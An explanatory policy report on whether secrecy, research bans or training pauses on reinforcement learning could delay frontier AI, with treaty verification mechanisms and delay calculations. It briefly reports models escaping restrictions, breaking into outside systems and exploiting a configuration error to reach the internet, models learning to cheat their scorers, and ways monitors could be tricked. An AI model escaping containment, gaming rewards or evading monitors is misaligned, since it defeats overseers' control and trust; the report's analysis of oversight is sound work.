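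Help with security could also remove some of the disadvantages of secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies may need it for the strictest protections against espionage. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI laboratories have started hiring people from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. A developer with cleared staff and government vetting could keep working under a rule that forced a university group to stop. Gross similarly found in the wartime patent records that contractors could sometimes share secret inventions, while other companies left the field.

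A company's security status can change, however. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defence Department designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. RUSI notes that OpenAI and Google stayed mostly quiet and sought their own agreements with the security agencies. If the government favours some frontier developers, it could speed them up as much as it slows the others, and so have little effect on when the most advanced systems arrive.

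People can use the same framing to argue against any restriction that slows American companies. If AI decides which country is stronger, every month of delay seems to help China. The June order drew this argument almost immediately. Keven Knight, who runs the security company Talion, told ITPro that the United States needed to stop limiting access to Anthropic's models soon because a Chinese company had just launched a similar system. That is one executive's reading, and Anthropic's concessions are a simpler explanation for why the controls ended. But officials who justify a rule by pointing to a rival will find it hard to keep the rule once the rival seems to be catching up.

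Other governments may respond by building their own models. RUSI describes how allied countries learned from the order that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. Around the same time, a group of British companies announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission proposed measures to build up Europe's computing industry. Some of these plans predate the order, and few may ever produce a frontier system. If they succeed, a restriction that delayed American developers would also have added new developers abroad.

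### Outside safety researchers

Researchers outside the AI companies test whether models are dangerous and whether their safeguards work. They have neither security clearances nor the companies' commercial influence, so they are easy to exclude. RUSI warns that these evaluators will need more access as models become more capable, and that nobody has agreed how much is enough. The executive order of 2 June sets up voluntary government review of some models before release. The threshold is classified, so outsiders can't see which models qualify or why.

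Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic let the British government's AI Security Institute and several private organisations test the safeguards. ITPro later reported that the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time the institute had missed the tests before an Anthropic release. The reason isn't known, so the change isn't evidence that security pressure caused it. Anthropic has, however, arranged for outside specialists from the consultancy Accenture to monitor its development work from inside the company. Such contractors may see more than university researchers ever did, but they are less free to publish it.

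Safety testing inside a company could also suffer. Separate American rules on weapons technology normally deny licences to Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, companies may have to keep those employees away from tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model. A Chinese researcher could then continue doing RL on coding tasks but could not help check whether the resulting model can assist in making a biological weapon. Such a rule would slow some safety research more than it slows progress in capability.

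The case for secrecy is stronger when a paper would itself help people cause harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing helps attackers little if they would have found the result anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders a lot if they wouldn't otherwise have known about the problem, an effective fix exists, and they can easily install it wherever it's needed.

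Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can usually write a repair within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver it to millions of computers. Many misuses of AI don't meet them. In one case Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion alone doesn't justify a ban.

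They also suggest that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. DeepSeek and ByteDance are mostly above that zone for RL methods, because they can work out new ones themselves. A hobbyist with one graphics card is below it. Universities, start-ups and medium-sized companies are inside it, and so are some states and criminal groups with moderate resources. Restricting papers would therefore delay smaller actors, including harmful ones, more than it would delay the strongest Chinese developers.

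Some safety research on RL is more like research on software flaws than research on fake voices. When a model learns to cheat its scorer, a few developers can fix their scorers centrally, and they have a commercial reason to do so. An outsider who publishes the loophole helps them, and an attacker would probably gain little from knowing it. A rule that treated all RL research as sensitive would hold back such a paper along with methods for making models more capable, unless it exempted safety work. With an exemption, officials would have to decide which papers qualify, and many would be hard to classify because a scorer that models can't cheat also makes RL work better.

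## Would banning the research work better than keeping it secret?

Secrecy limits who may know about research, but people with clearance can continue it. The Manhattan Project was secret and still produced a bomb in about three years. A ban would stop the cleared teams too, so it targets the most advanced research directly. Secrecy slows that research only as a side effect, by restricting what teams can share with each other, requiring staff to be vetted, and cutting off outside ideas.

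A law against publishing RL methods would be a secrecy rule if OpenAI or a government laboratory were still allowed to develop them, and part of a ban if they were not.

A ban in one country would not delay advanced AI for long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose a ban that nearly every country would join.

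### The draft agreement of November 2025

Like Barnett, Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They think that could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, but the drafters acknowledge that neither government currently has the political will for it.

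The draft restricts improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly increase what models can do or greatly reduce the compute they need. This includes post-training, so the draft covers RL on language models. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal.

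Under these terms, a robot arm that learns to grip by trial and error would probably be exempt, while a better version of GRPO for language models would be restricted if the improvement were large enough. Researchers often can't know in advance how large an improvement will be. Yu and colleagues, for example, had to run experiments to learn how much each of their changes to GRPO mattered. An international office would settle such questions and sort restricted research into a controlled category, which could continue under monitoring, and a prohibited one.

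Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting publication and funding in their own countries, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A ban on publication alone would mostly affect universities and start-ups. Limits on funding could also affect the largest companies, if the limits covered private investment as well as public grants. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. An international centre founded in 1994 paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work.

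The drafters also outline six stages through which countries might reach the full agreement. The first two consist of joint declarations, hotlines and exchanges of information between Washington and Beijing. Negotiations on research limits begin only in the third stage.

### Why the draft also limits chips

The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a new run of that size would be illegal. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

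If research continued, these limits would become less effective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the time until a run of 10^22 operations can match one of 10^24 today is

$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{24}/10^{22})}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

After that, a developer could train a model as capable as today's largest legal one without asking permission. A single discovery could shorten the wait. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. But Gundlach and colleagues found that new algorithms had helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones, so small runs may improve more slowly than the average suggests.

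Banning research without limiting chips would also leave a large gap, because companies could keep improving their models by using more compute with methods they already know. For RL, they could run an existing training method for longer and on more tasks.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Countries that don't trust one another would want evidence that the others had stopped the research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) uses the draft agreement to examine how they could get this evidence, without deciding which research to prohibit. He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five, including all three in the last group, are ways to prevent violations rather than detect them.

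| Group | Mechanisms | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Somebody inside has to come forward |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | An AI system screens all code for new training methods | Staff may trick it or keep some code from it |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Inspectors check training runs for unfamiliar methods | Does not cover secret data centres |
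| Non-proliferation | 3 | Companies secure their algorithms and RL environments | Short ideas leak easily |

Of the ways to enforce a ban, whistleblowing is among the easiest to set up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants' families as well.

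The check on training runs would make discoveries hard to use. A covert group might find a better RL method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be under inspection. If inspectors found a method there that nobody had known before the ban, they would have evidence of illegal research.

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state programme with skilled security and perhaps its own data centres, which intelligence agencies and whistleblowers have the best chance of finding. The second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is usually law-abiding. Inspectors know where it is, so they can review its code and station auditors in its offices. The third is a rogue academic or small group, possibly acting out of conviction. They would probably progress slowly, and some might reveal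 themselves by posting their results.

Inspectors would have a limited number of people to watch. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the researchers who matter, though the count could run from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. The draft agreement puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000. That estimate is based on the 2,708 contributors named in six developers' publications, with an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

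These counts cover only people already in the field. The quick university projects that followed R1 suggest that many more people could do some RL research after reading the existing papers. But few of them could run a frontier project.

### What the 1 to 10 per cent guess rests on

Scher guesses that if frontier AI research became a crime, the total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

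He reasons that people and companies usually obey the law, particularly when they might go to prison, and that illegal research would carry a stigma and lose its investors. He cites a review of research on deterring crime, but no survey of AI researchers or example of a banned science that he could have used to calculate the range. His argument gives good reason to expect effort to fall a lot, but very little reason to choose 10% over 1% or 30%.

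The guess is most convincing for companies and least convincing for governments. No board would approve large spending on an illegal product, but a state that orders secret research won't prosecute the people who do it.

It also matters who continues the research after a ban. If 30,000 researchers were active before it, 1 to 10% of them would be 300 to 3,000 people. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. A few hundred experts in one state laboratory with plenty of chips could therefore do far more than the same number working alone in different countries. The percentage would also have to be revised if AI systems could do the research without people.

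Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more optimistic. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations. They give no evidence for the number. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form underground networks. They would leave those networks to police and intelligence agencies.

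### Hidden experiments and automated researchers

Small experiments are the hardest part of research to detect. Barnett found that about half of 36 pretraining innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which leads Scher to concede that clusters of that size are effectively undetectable. The draft agreement leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so governments would have to find illegal work on them through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. Its drafters acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware would be harder to notice than a large project.

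Scher replies that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers must eventually use more chips, which makes them easier to detect. The ScaleRL results partly support him, because a hidden group that could do only short runs would sometimes choose the wrong settings. Sixteen H100s would also take more than a year to supply the 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train R1. But some of the changes in *DAPO* can be derived from the formula alone, and a hidden group could find more like them. A ban would probably slow the discovery of such tricks but not end it.

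AI systems that do research would make hidden work even easier. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). A covert project now needs both chips and rare experts, but with such a system it would need only chips, and it could run as many copies of the system as those chips allowed.

However, Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people would. Companies already screen requests to their models and could add AI research to the requests they forbid. This works only on chips that inspectors know about, and running a trained model takes relatively few chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want the agreement in force before anyone trains a model that can do much of the research. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to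 matter.

### Surveillance and states that cheat

Some of the mechanisms would be very intrusive. Researchers in high-risk fields might have to use work computers with monitoring software, leave their phones outside secure buildings, and be interviewed by foreign inspectors. Scher's list also includes lie detector tests. The CIA and the National Security Agency require these for their staff, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

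Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Where possible, he would use automated checks that alert a human only when they find something suspicious. That would protect trade secrets and privacy better than a resident inspector, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as suspicious. In the United States, reviewing papers before publication would also raise the constitutional objection to prior restraint.

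Scher and colleagues argue that the current course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because the first superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly fewer than ten people. Their argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive fairly soon and that its makers will be able to control it. A reader who doubts either assumption has much less reason to accept the surveillance.

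A government might also sign the agreement and then cheat or withdraw. The draft requires a withdrawing country to give a year's notice and, during that year, to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The drafters admit that this would be difficult to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The drafters suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each country shut down the other's clusters.

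The inspection rules are a bigger weakness than the withdrawal terms. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need the consensus of the agreement's governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies, satellites and informants, which the draft explicitly allows. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, no country can refuse such an inspection, but Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one.

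### Should governments regulate ideas at all?

Caputo thinks regulating information might be necessary in a few extremely dangerous areas but "should not be a main strategy" for frontier AI. He argues that officials would struggle to know which ideas to regulate, that registering possible breakthroughs with the government would burden research, and that the powers would invite abuse. He also doubts such rules would work for long, citing how quickly DeepSeek matched o1.

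The last argument is stronger against secrecy than against a ban. DeepSeek could match o1 because it was free to do the research and sell the result, and a ban that China enforced would have stopped it. Caputo's other objections apply to a ban at least as strongly. A ban has to describe research that nobody has done yet, rather than cover a list of existing documents as a secrecy rule can.

Openness also has some advantages for a government that wants to slow AI. Officials can read published methods, and companies have less reason to race for a discovery they can't keep to themselves. But if someone published a far more efficient training method, every covert project would have it the same day.

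### Stopping training runs: the pauses of 2026

Governments could avoid most of the difficulty of defining which ideas to restrict by stopping large training runs instead. A run takes place on specific chips in one building, and its owner can switch it off. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off some of their own RL training in the summer and autumn of 2026, after their models broke into outside computer systems or escaped restrictions during tests and training.

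| Developer and time | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Other research and work on products |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Longer than two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, around August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Not stated in detail |
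| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Security tests using AI agents |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August, when the largest run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after the announcement, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

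Anthropic's pause was narrower than some coverage suggested. Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers only to higher-risk RL environments. By 31 August most RL had resumed, while some of those environments awaited staff review or better monitoring software.

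OpenAI stopped training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it repaired the flaws they found. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

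Neither company has published an estimate of how much later its next models will arrive. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that it had delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model, but it didn't say by how long. The two OpenAI pauses of known length total 25 days. They probably delayed progress by less than that, because researchers could still plan, analyse earlier results and run smaller experiments. The longer hold on the largest run could have delayed it more.

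The new monitoring may have a more lasting effect than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored. If generating attempts takes 80% of the compute in an RL run, monitoring all of them would increase the run's total compute by about 16%. OpenAI can buy more chips to compensate, and monitoring may need less compute as the software improves.

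Anthropic had also tried something closer to a research freeze. In April 2026, it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, so it stopped all changes to the ones it used in production for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of these environments and returned the faulty ones to use only after fixing them. The freeze delayed new environments, but it also removed tasks on which models had been learning to cheat, so it may have improved later training.

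These pauses show that a developer can stop a large run quickly if it chooses to. They are weaker evidence about how a government order would work, because both companies chose to stop while competitors continued, and decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart. Outsiders also had to rely on the companies' own accounts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. In August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

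## How long a delay could restrictions on reinforcement learning cause?

A simple calculation can show which assumptions about the length of a delay matter most. The one below is an illustration, not a forecast.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of $C$ each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of $A$ each year. Effective compute combines the two. It is the amount of compute that would give the same result with today's methods, and it grows by a factor of $C \times A$ a year. The number of years needed for a gain of $G$ in effective compute is therefore

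$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln C + \ln A}$$

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put $C$ at roughly 5 and $A$ at roughly 3. With those values, a thousandfold gain takes

$$t = \frac{6.91}{1.61 + 1.10} = 2.55 \text{ years}$$

A thousandfold gain is roughly the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. By its central estimate of the effect of extra compute, a thousandfold gain adds 1.16 points on that scale, and GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, close to the 31 months in the calculation, but the match is partly luck because the conversion from compute to points is very uncertain.

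Suppose a rule halves the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, so that the same improvement takes two years instead of one. $A$ then falls from 3 to 1.73, the square root of 3, and the thousandfold gain takes 3.20 years, about 8 months longer. But RL accounts for only part of algorithmic progress. If its share is one third and the rule halves only that share, the delay is about 2 months.

The table shows the delay in months for three values of $A$. $C$ is 5 except where the rule slows compute growth.

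| Effect of the rule | A = 3 | A = 6 | A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (total time for the gain) | 31 | 24 | 21 |
| Halves RL's third of algorithmic progress | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Ends RL's third of algorithmic progress | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Halves all algorithmic progress | +8 | +9 | +9 |
| Halves compute growth | +13 | +8 | +5 |
| Ends all algorithmic progress | +21 | +27 | +30 |

The delay from halving algorithmic progress barely depends on $A$. A higher $A$ makes algorithms a larger part of progress, which lengthens the delay from slowing them, but also shortens the total time, and the two effects nearly cancel. With $C$ at 5, halving all algorithmic progress delays a thousandfold gain by at most nine months, whatever the value of $A$. The delay from slower compute growth depends much more on $A$. It is longer than the delay from slower algorithmic progress if $C$ is larger than $A$, and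 shorter if $C$ is smaller.

RL's one-third share of algorithmic progress is a guess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the best share of training compute to spend on RL rose from about 20% to about 28% as model size rose from 50 million to 680 million parameters. This is only a loose check, because it measures share of compute rather than share of progress, and frontier models are far larger. If RL's share of algorithmic progress were two thirds, halving RL's contribution would delay progress by about 5 months instead of 2.

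The assumption that a rule would halve the speed of RL progress is also a guess. American biochemists published about a third fewer papers after the First World War cut them off from German research. If a rule slowed RL progress by a third instead, the delay would be about six weeks.

These delays grow the longer the rule lasts. If the rule halves RL's third, a year's worth of progress takes just under 13 months. A government that repealed the rule after one year would have delayed the frontier by less than a month.

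### How fast do methods improve?

The value of 3 for $A$ comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares this with a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The latter estimate uses the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper chips, so it measures how efficiently models run rather than how efficiently developers train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

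Ho, Denain and colleagues reached a higher figure by another route. They took families of Llama models, which Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes, and measured how ability rose with compute. On average, it rose 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The best models of each period also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute didn't explain. Converting that gain into saved compute gives

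$$A = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The 0.168 figure is the weak point because it comes from only three families of four models each. Using one family alone gives an $A$ of 4, using another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the family that gives 20 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, it fits a trend to the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then averages the trends with subjective weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such fits depend on a handful of models, and that one fit implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Its best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. *The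 Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the range of estimates as 3 to 60. Even with $A$ at 60, halving all algorithmic progress would add only about 8 months to the time needed for the thousandfold gain, and halving only RL's third of that progress would add about 2 months.

Most of these estimates mainly reflect pretraining. Developers publish so little about their post-training compute that researchers can't estimate a reliable trend. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others excluded post-training, and later ones include only some of its gains. For post-training, Epoch AI lists an informal figure from Anthropic of a factor of 3 a year, which Anthropic gave no reasoning for. It also lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks.

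That tenfold gain came in one jump, whereas the calculation assumes smooth progress. At the usual pace, a tenfold gain in effective compute takes ln 10 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If a rule had prevented anyone from discovering how to train reasoning models, and nothing had replaced the discovery, progress on such benchmarks might have been about 10 months behind. The 2-month estimate for halving RL's share is therefore an average. The delay could be much longer if a rule happened to block the next large discovery, or close to zero if it blocked only small improvements.

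Much of $A$ may also come from better data rather than better algorithms. A writer at Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of it, and counts spending on RL environments as spending on data. If so, the delays in the table apply only to a rule that also covers environments.

### What the calculation leaves out

Developers would look for substitutes for RL, which would shorten the delay. Caputo describes an earlier change of course around the end of 2024, when leading companies, reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, turned to reasoning methods. A rule on RL would push some of that effort back towards pretraining, or towards cleaner data, longer thinking time and training on a model's own best answers. If these recovered half of the lost progress, the delay would shrink from 2 months to 1 month.

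The substitutes have limits. One estimate that Caputo cites puts the world's stock of text at around 300 trillion tokens, less than seven times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4.1-Flash. Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train that model. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps developers behind the frontier more than those at it. Public evidence doesn't show how well any of these methods could replace RL for long tasks such as operating a computer.

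Slower growth in compute would lengthen the delay. If a rule made each new chip less useful, investors might pay for fewer of them. If $C$ fell from 5 to 4 while the rule halved RL's third, the thousandfold gain would take about 5 extra months instead of 2. Compute growth may also slow for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, and can't do so indefinitely. If $C$ had already fallen to 2.5, halving RL's third would add about 4 months, because algorithms would make up more of the remaining progress.

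The calculation also treats $C$ and $A$ as independent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many algorithmic gains depend on scale, restricting research would delay the frontier less than the table suggests, and restricting compute would delay it more.

Private research would shorten the delay from secrecy, since frontier developers already withhold much of their RL work and could continue that work. If secrecy slowed RL progress at the frontier by 10% instead of 50%, the thousandfold gain would arrive less than two weeks late.

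A large cut in research effort may slow progress by a smaller proportion, because researchers duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by making the rate of progress proportional to $R^\lambda$, where $R$ is research output and $\lambda$ is at most 1. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, halving research output would cut the rate by 29%. With the same $\lambda$, if a ban on all frontier research reduced effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, as Scher guesses, algorithmic progress would continue at 10–32% of its earlier rate. With $A$ at 3 and compute still growing fivefold a year, the thousandfold gain would then arrive 12 to 18 months late.

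### When AI systems do the research

These results leave out AI systems that do research, and this omission could change them more than any other. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research AI can do on them with a given stock of chips. Both have to improve for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

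Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that must exceed 1. For efficiency, a return of 1 means that doubling the total research done so far also doubles the supply of automated research. His central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

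In Tadepalli's equations, a rule that made all research less productive by a fixed proportion would make everything happen later but would not change either return. It therefore would not prevent the acceleration, even though 1.07 is so close to the threshold. To do that, a rule would have to make new ideas run out faster or reduce how much each one helps.

The delay could still be long relative to the time remaining. If chips and staff are fixed, halving research productivity doubles the time needed for each further gain, for example from six months to twelve. In the earlier calculation, halving the rate of algorithmic progress lengthened the total time by only a quarter, because compute kept growing. A ban that stopped automated research would therefore matter more than the table suggests. Secrecy would probably matter less, because a developer could run many copies of an AI researcher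 inside one secure building and would need fewer outside ideas and fewer staff with security clearances.

Tadepalli considers only the compute needed to run automated researchers, and leaves out the compute for their experiments and for training new models, either of which could be a bottleneck. Epoch AI's author expects such bottlenecks to be strong, and is inclined to doubt that automating research would make progress accelerate dramatically. He adds that AI systems might get around the bottlenecks by building better RL environments, in which case a control on environments could have a larger effect than one on formulas.

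### The delay to a rival

A rival's delay depends on different things. What matters is the gap between the date when it would have learned a method from others and the date when it gets the method anyway, by discovery or through a leak:

$$\text{delay} = \max\left(0,\; \min(T_{\text{find}},\, T_{\text{leak}}) - T_{\text{publish}}\right)$$

Each $T$ is the number of months between the method's invention and the rival's first use of it by that route. Suppose the rival would first use the method after 3 months if it learned of it from a paper, after 5 months if it learned of it from a departing employee, and after 9 months if its own researchers had to discover it. Secrecy then delays the rival by 2 months, or by 6 if no employee leaks the method. If the rival's own researchers would have discovered the method and put it to use within 2 months, secrecy causes no delay.

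Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain valuable for years. An advantage can end when someone else discovers the method or a better one replaces it. They cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

AI developers learn a good deal from their rivals. Barnett catalogued 17 pretraining innovations for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had developed five of them. Even that share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. But the other twelve were already public, so a new rule could restrict only later innovations.

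The value of a secret also limits how far behind a rival can fall. At the frontier's usual pace, a rival that never found a method that halves the compute needed would fall only ln 2 / 2.71 = 0.26 years, or about 3 months, further behind. Missing ten methods that each cut the compute needed by a sixth would put it about 8 months further behind, if their effects multiplied fully.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for protecting such a collection in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that leading developers had largely stopped publishing, so their methods would increasingly diverge from those of outsiders. He also argued that these developers were working on the discoveries, including RL, that would take AI past the limits of its training text. He expected China to obtain these discoveries because of poor security, and wanted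 much stricter protection so that the United States would have a comfortable lead and enough time to make advanced AI safe.

Aschenbrenner estimated algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. At that rate, secrecy builds a lead slowly. If a rival's compute grew as fast as the frontier's, but it learned nothing from abroad and discovered nothing itself, it would fall behind by 0.41 years each year. That is the share of the frontier's annual progress that comes from algorithms (1.10 / 2.71, in natural logs). A two-year lead would take about five years of perfect secrecy, or three if chip controls also held the rival's compute growth to 2.5-fold a year. A rival that made some discoveries of its own would fall behind more slowly in either case.

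The argument for secrecy is stronger if automated research leads to sudden acceleration, because a lead of even a few months could become a very large gap in ability. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected automated AI researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. An Epoch AI article puts the chance of that much progress in a year at about 15%.

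Abiri, by contrast, expects national leads in AI to disappear within months, and Caputo doubts that rules on information would work for long. DeepSeek matched o1 quickly, which supports their view when the secret is a single method that customers can see working. It is weak evidence that rivals could match a large collection of hidden tricks as quickly.

### The delay to smaller actors

Smaller actors depend more on published methods because they can't increase their compute fivefold a year. Barnett reports that training performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, so $C$ is about 1.3 for a university group with a fixed budget. With $A$ at 3, the group needs about 20 months to increase its effective compute tenfold, while a frontier developer needs about 10. If a rule ended the third of algorithmic progress that comes from RL, the same gain would take the university group about 7 months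 longer and the frontier developer less than 2 months longer.

If only one country imposed a ban, the estimate for the university would probably be too high, because the group could still read foreign papers and download foreign models. Groups with little compute may also gain less from new methods, since some gains appear only at scale. But a ban that covered the group's own work could stop its RL research completely, an effect that calculations based on growth rates don't include.

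Medium-sized companies are in a better position. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, 16 at each of 1,568 tasks. For the larger model, generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights 43.5% and grading 12.7%. Many start-ups could raise $2.6 million, but they would also need a strong base model and money for staff and failed experiments. Such companies still fall in the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, where publication matters most.

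### Openness, speed and the race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the opposite policy, more openness, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written when most leading developers still published much of their work. He argues that openness spreads existing methods faster and reduces duplicated research. But if everyone can copy a discovery at once, companies may invest less in making discoveries. They would still have some incentive to invest, because a company that does its own research is better able to understand other people's, and the inventor of a method can profit from it while competitors are still learning to use it. Many talented researchers also prefer employers that let them publish, because papers build their reputations.

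Bostrom is unsure whether a general rule requiring openness would speed up progress or slow it down. He considers it plausible that voluntary openness by individual developers speeds it up, but expects small increases in openness to have at most a modest effect. By the same reasoning, a little more secrecy would slow AI only modestly, and might even encourage investment by protecting profits. His argument covers small changes, so it applies less well to a complete ban on publication. Leading developers have also become much more secretive since he wrote, so there is less openness at the frontier for a government to remove.

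Bostrom thinks openness has a larger effect on how close the race is. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, and more of them can stay near the front. The leader then can't easily pause for safety work. In Bostrom's example, a developer needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its finished system. If a less careful competitor is only a month behind, the developer would lose its lead by pausing that long.

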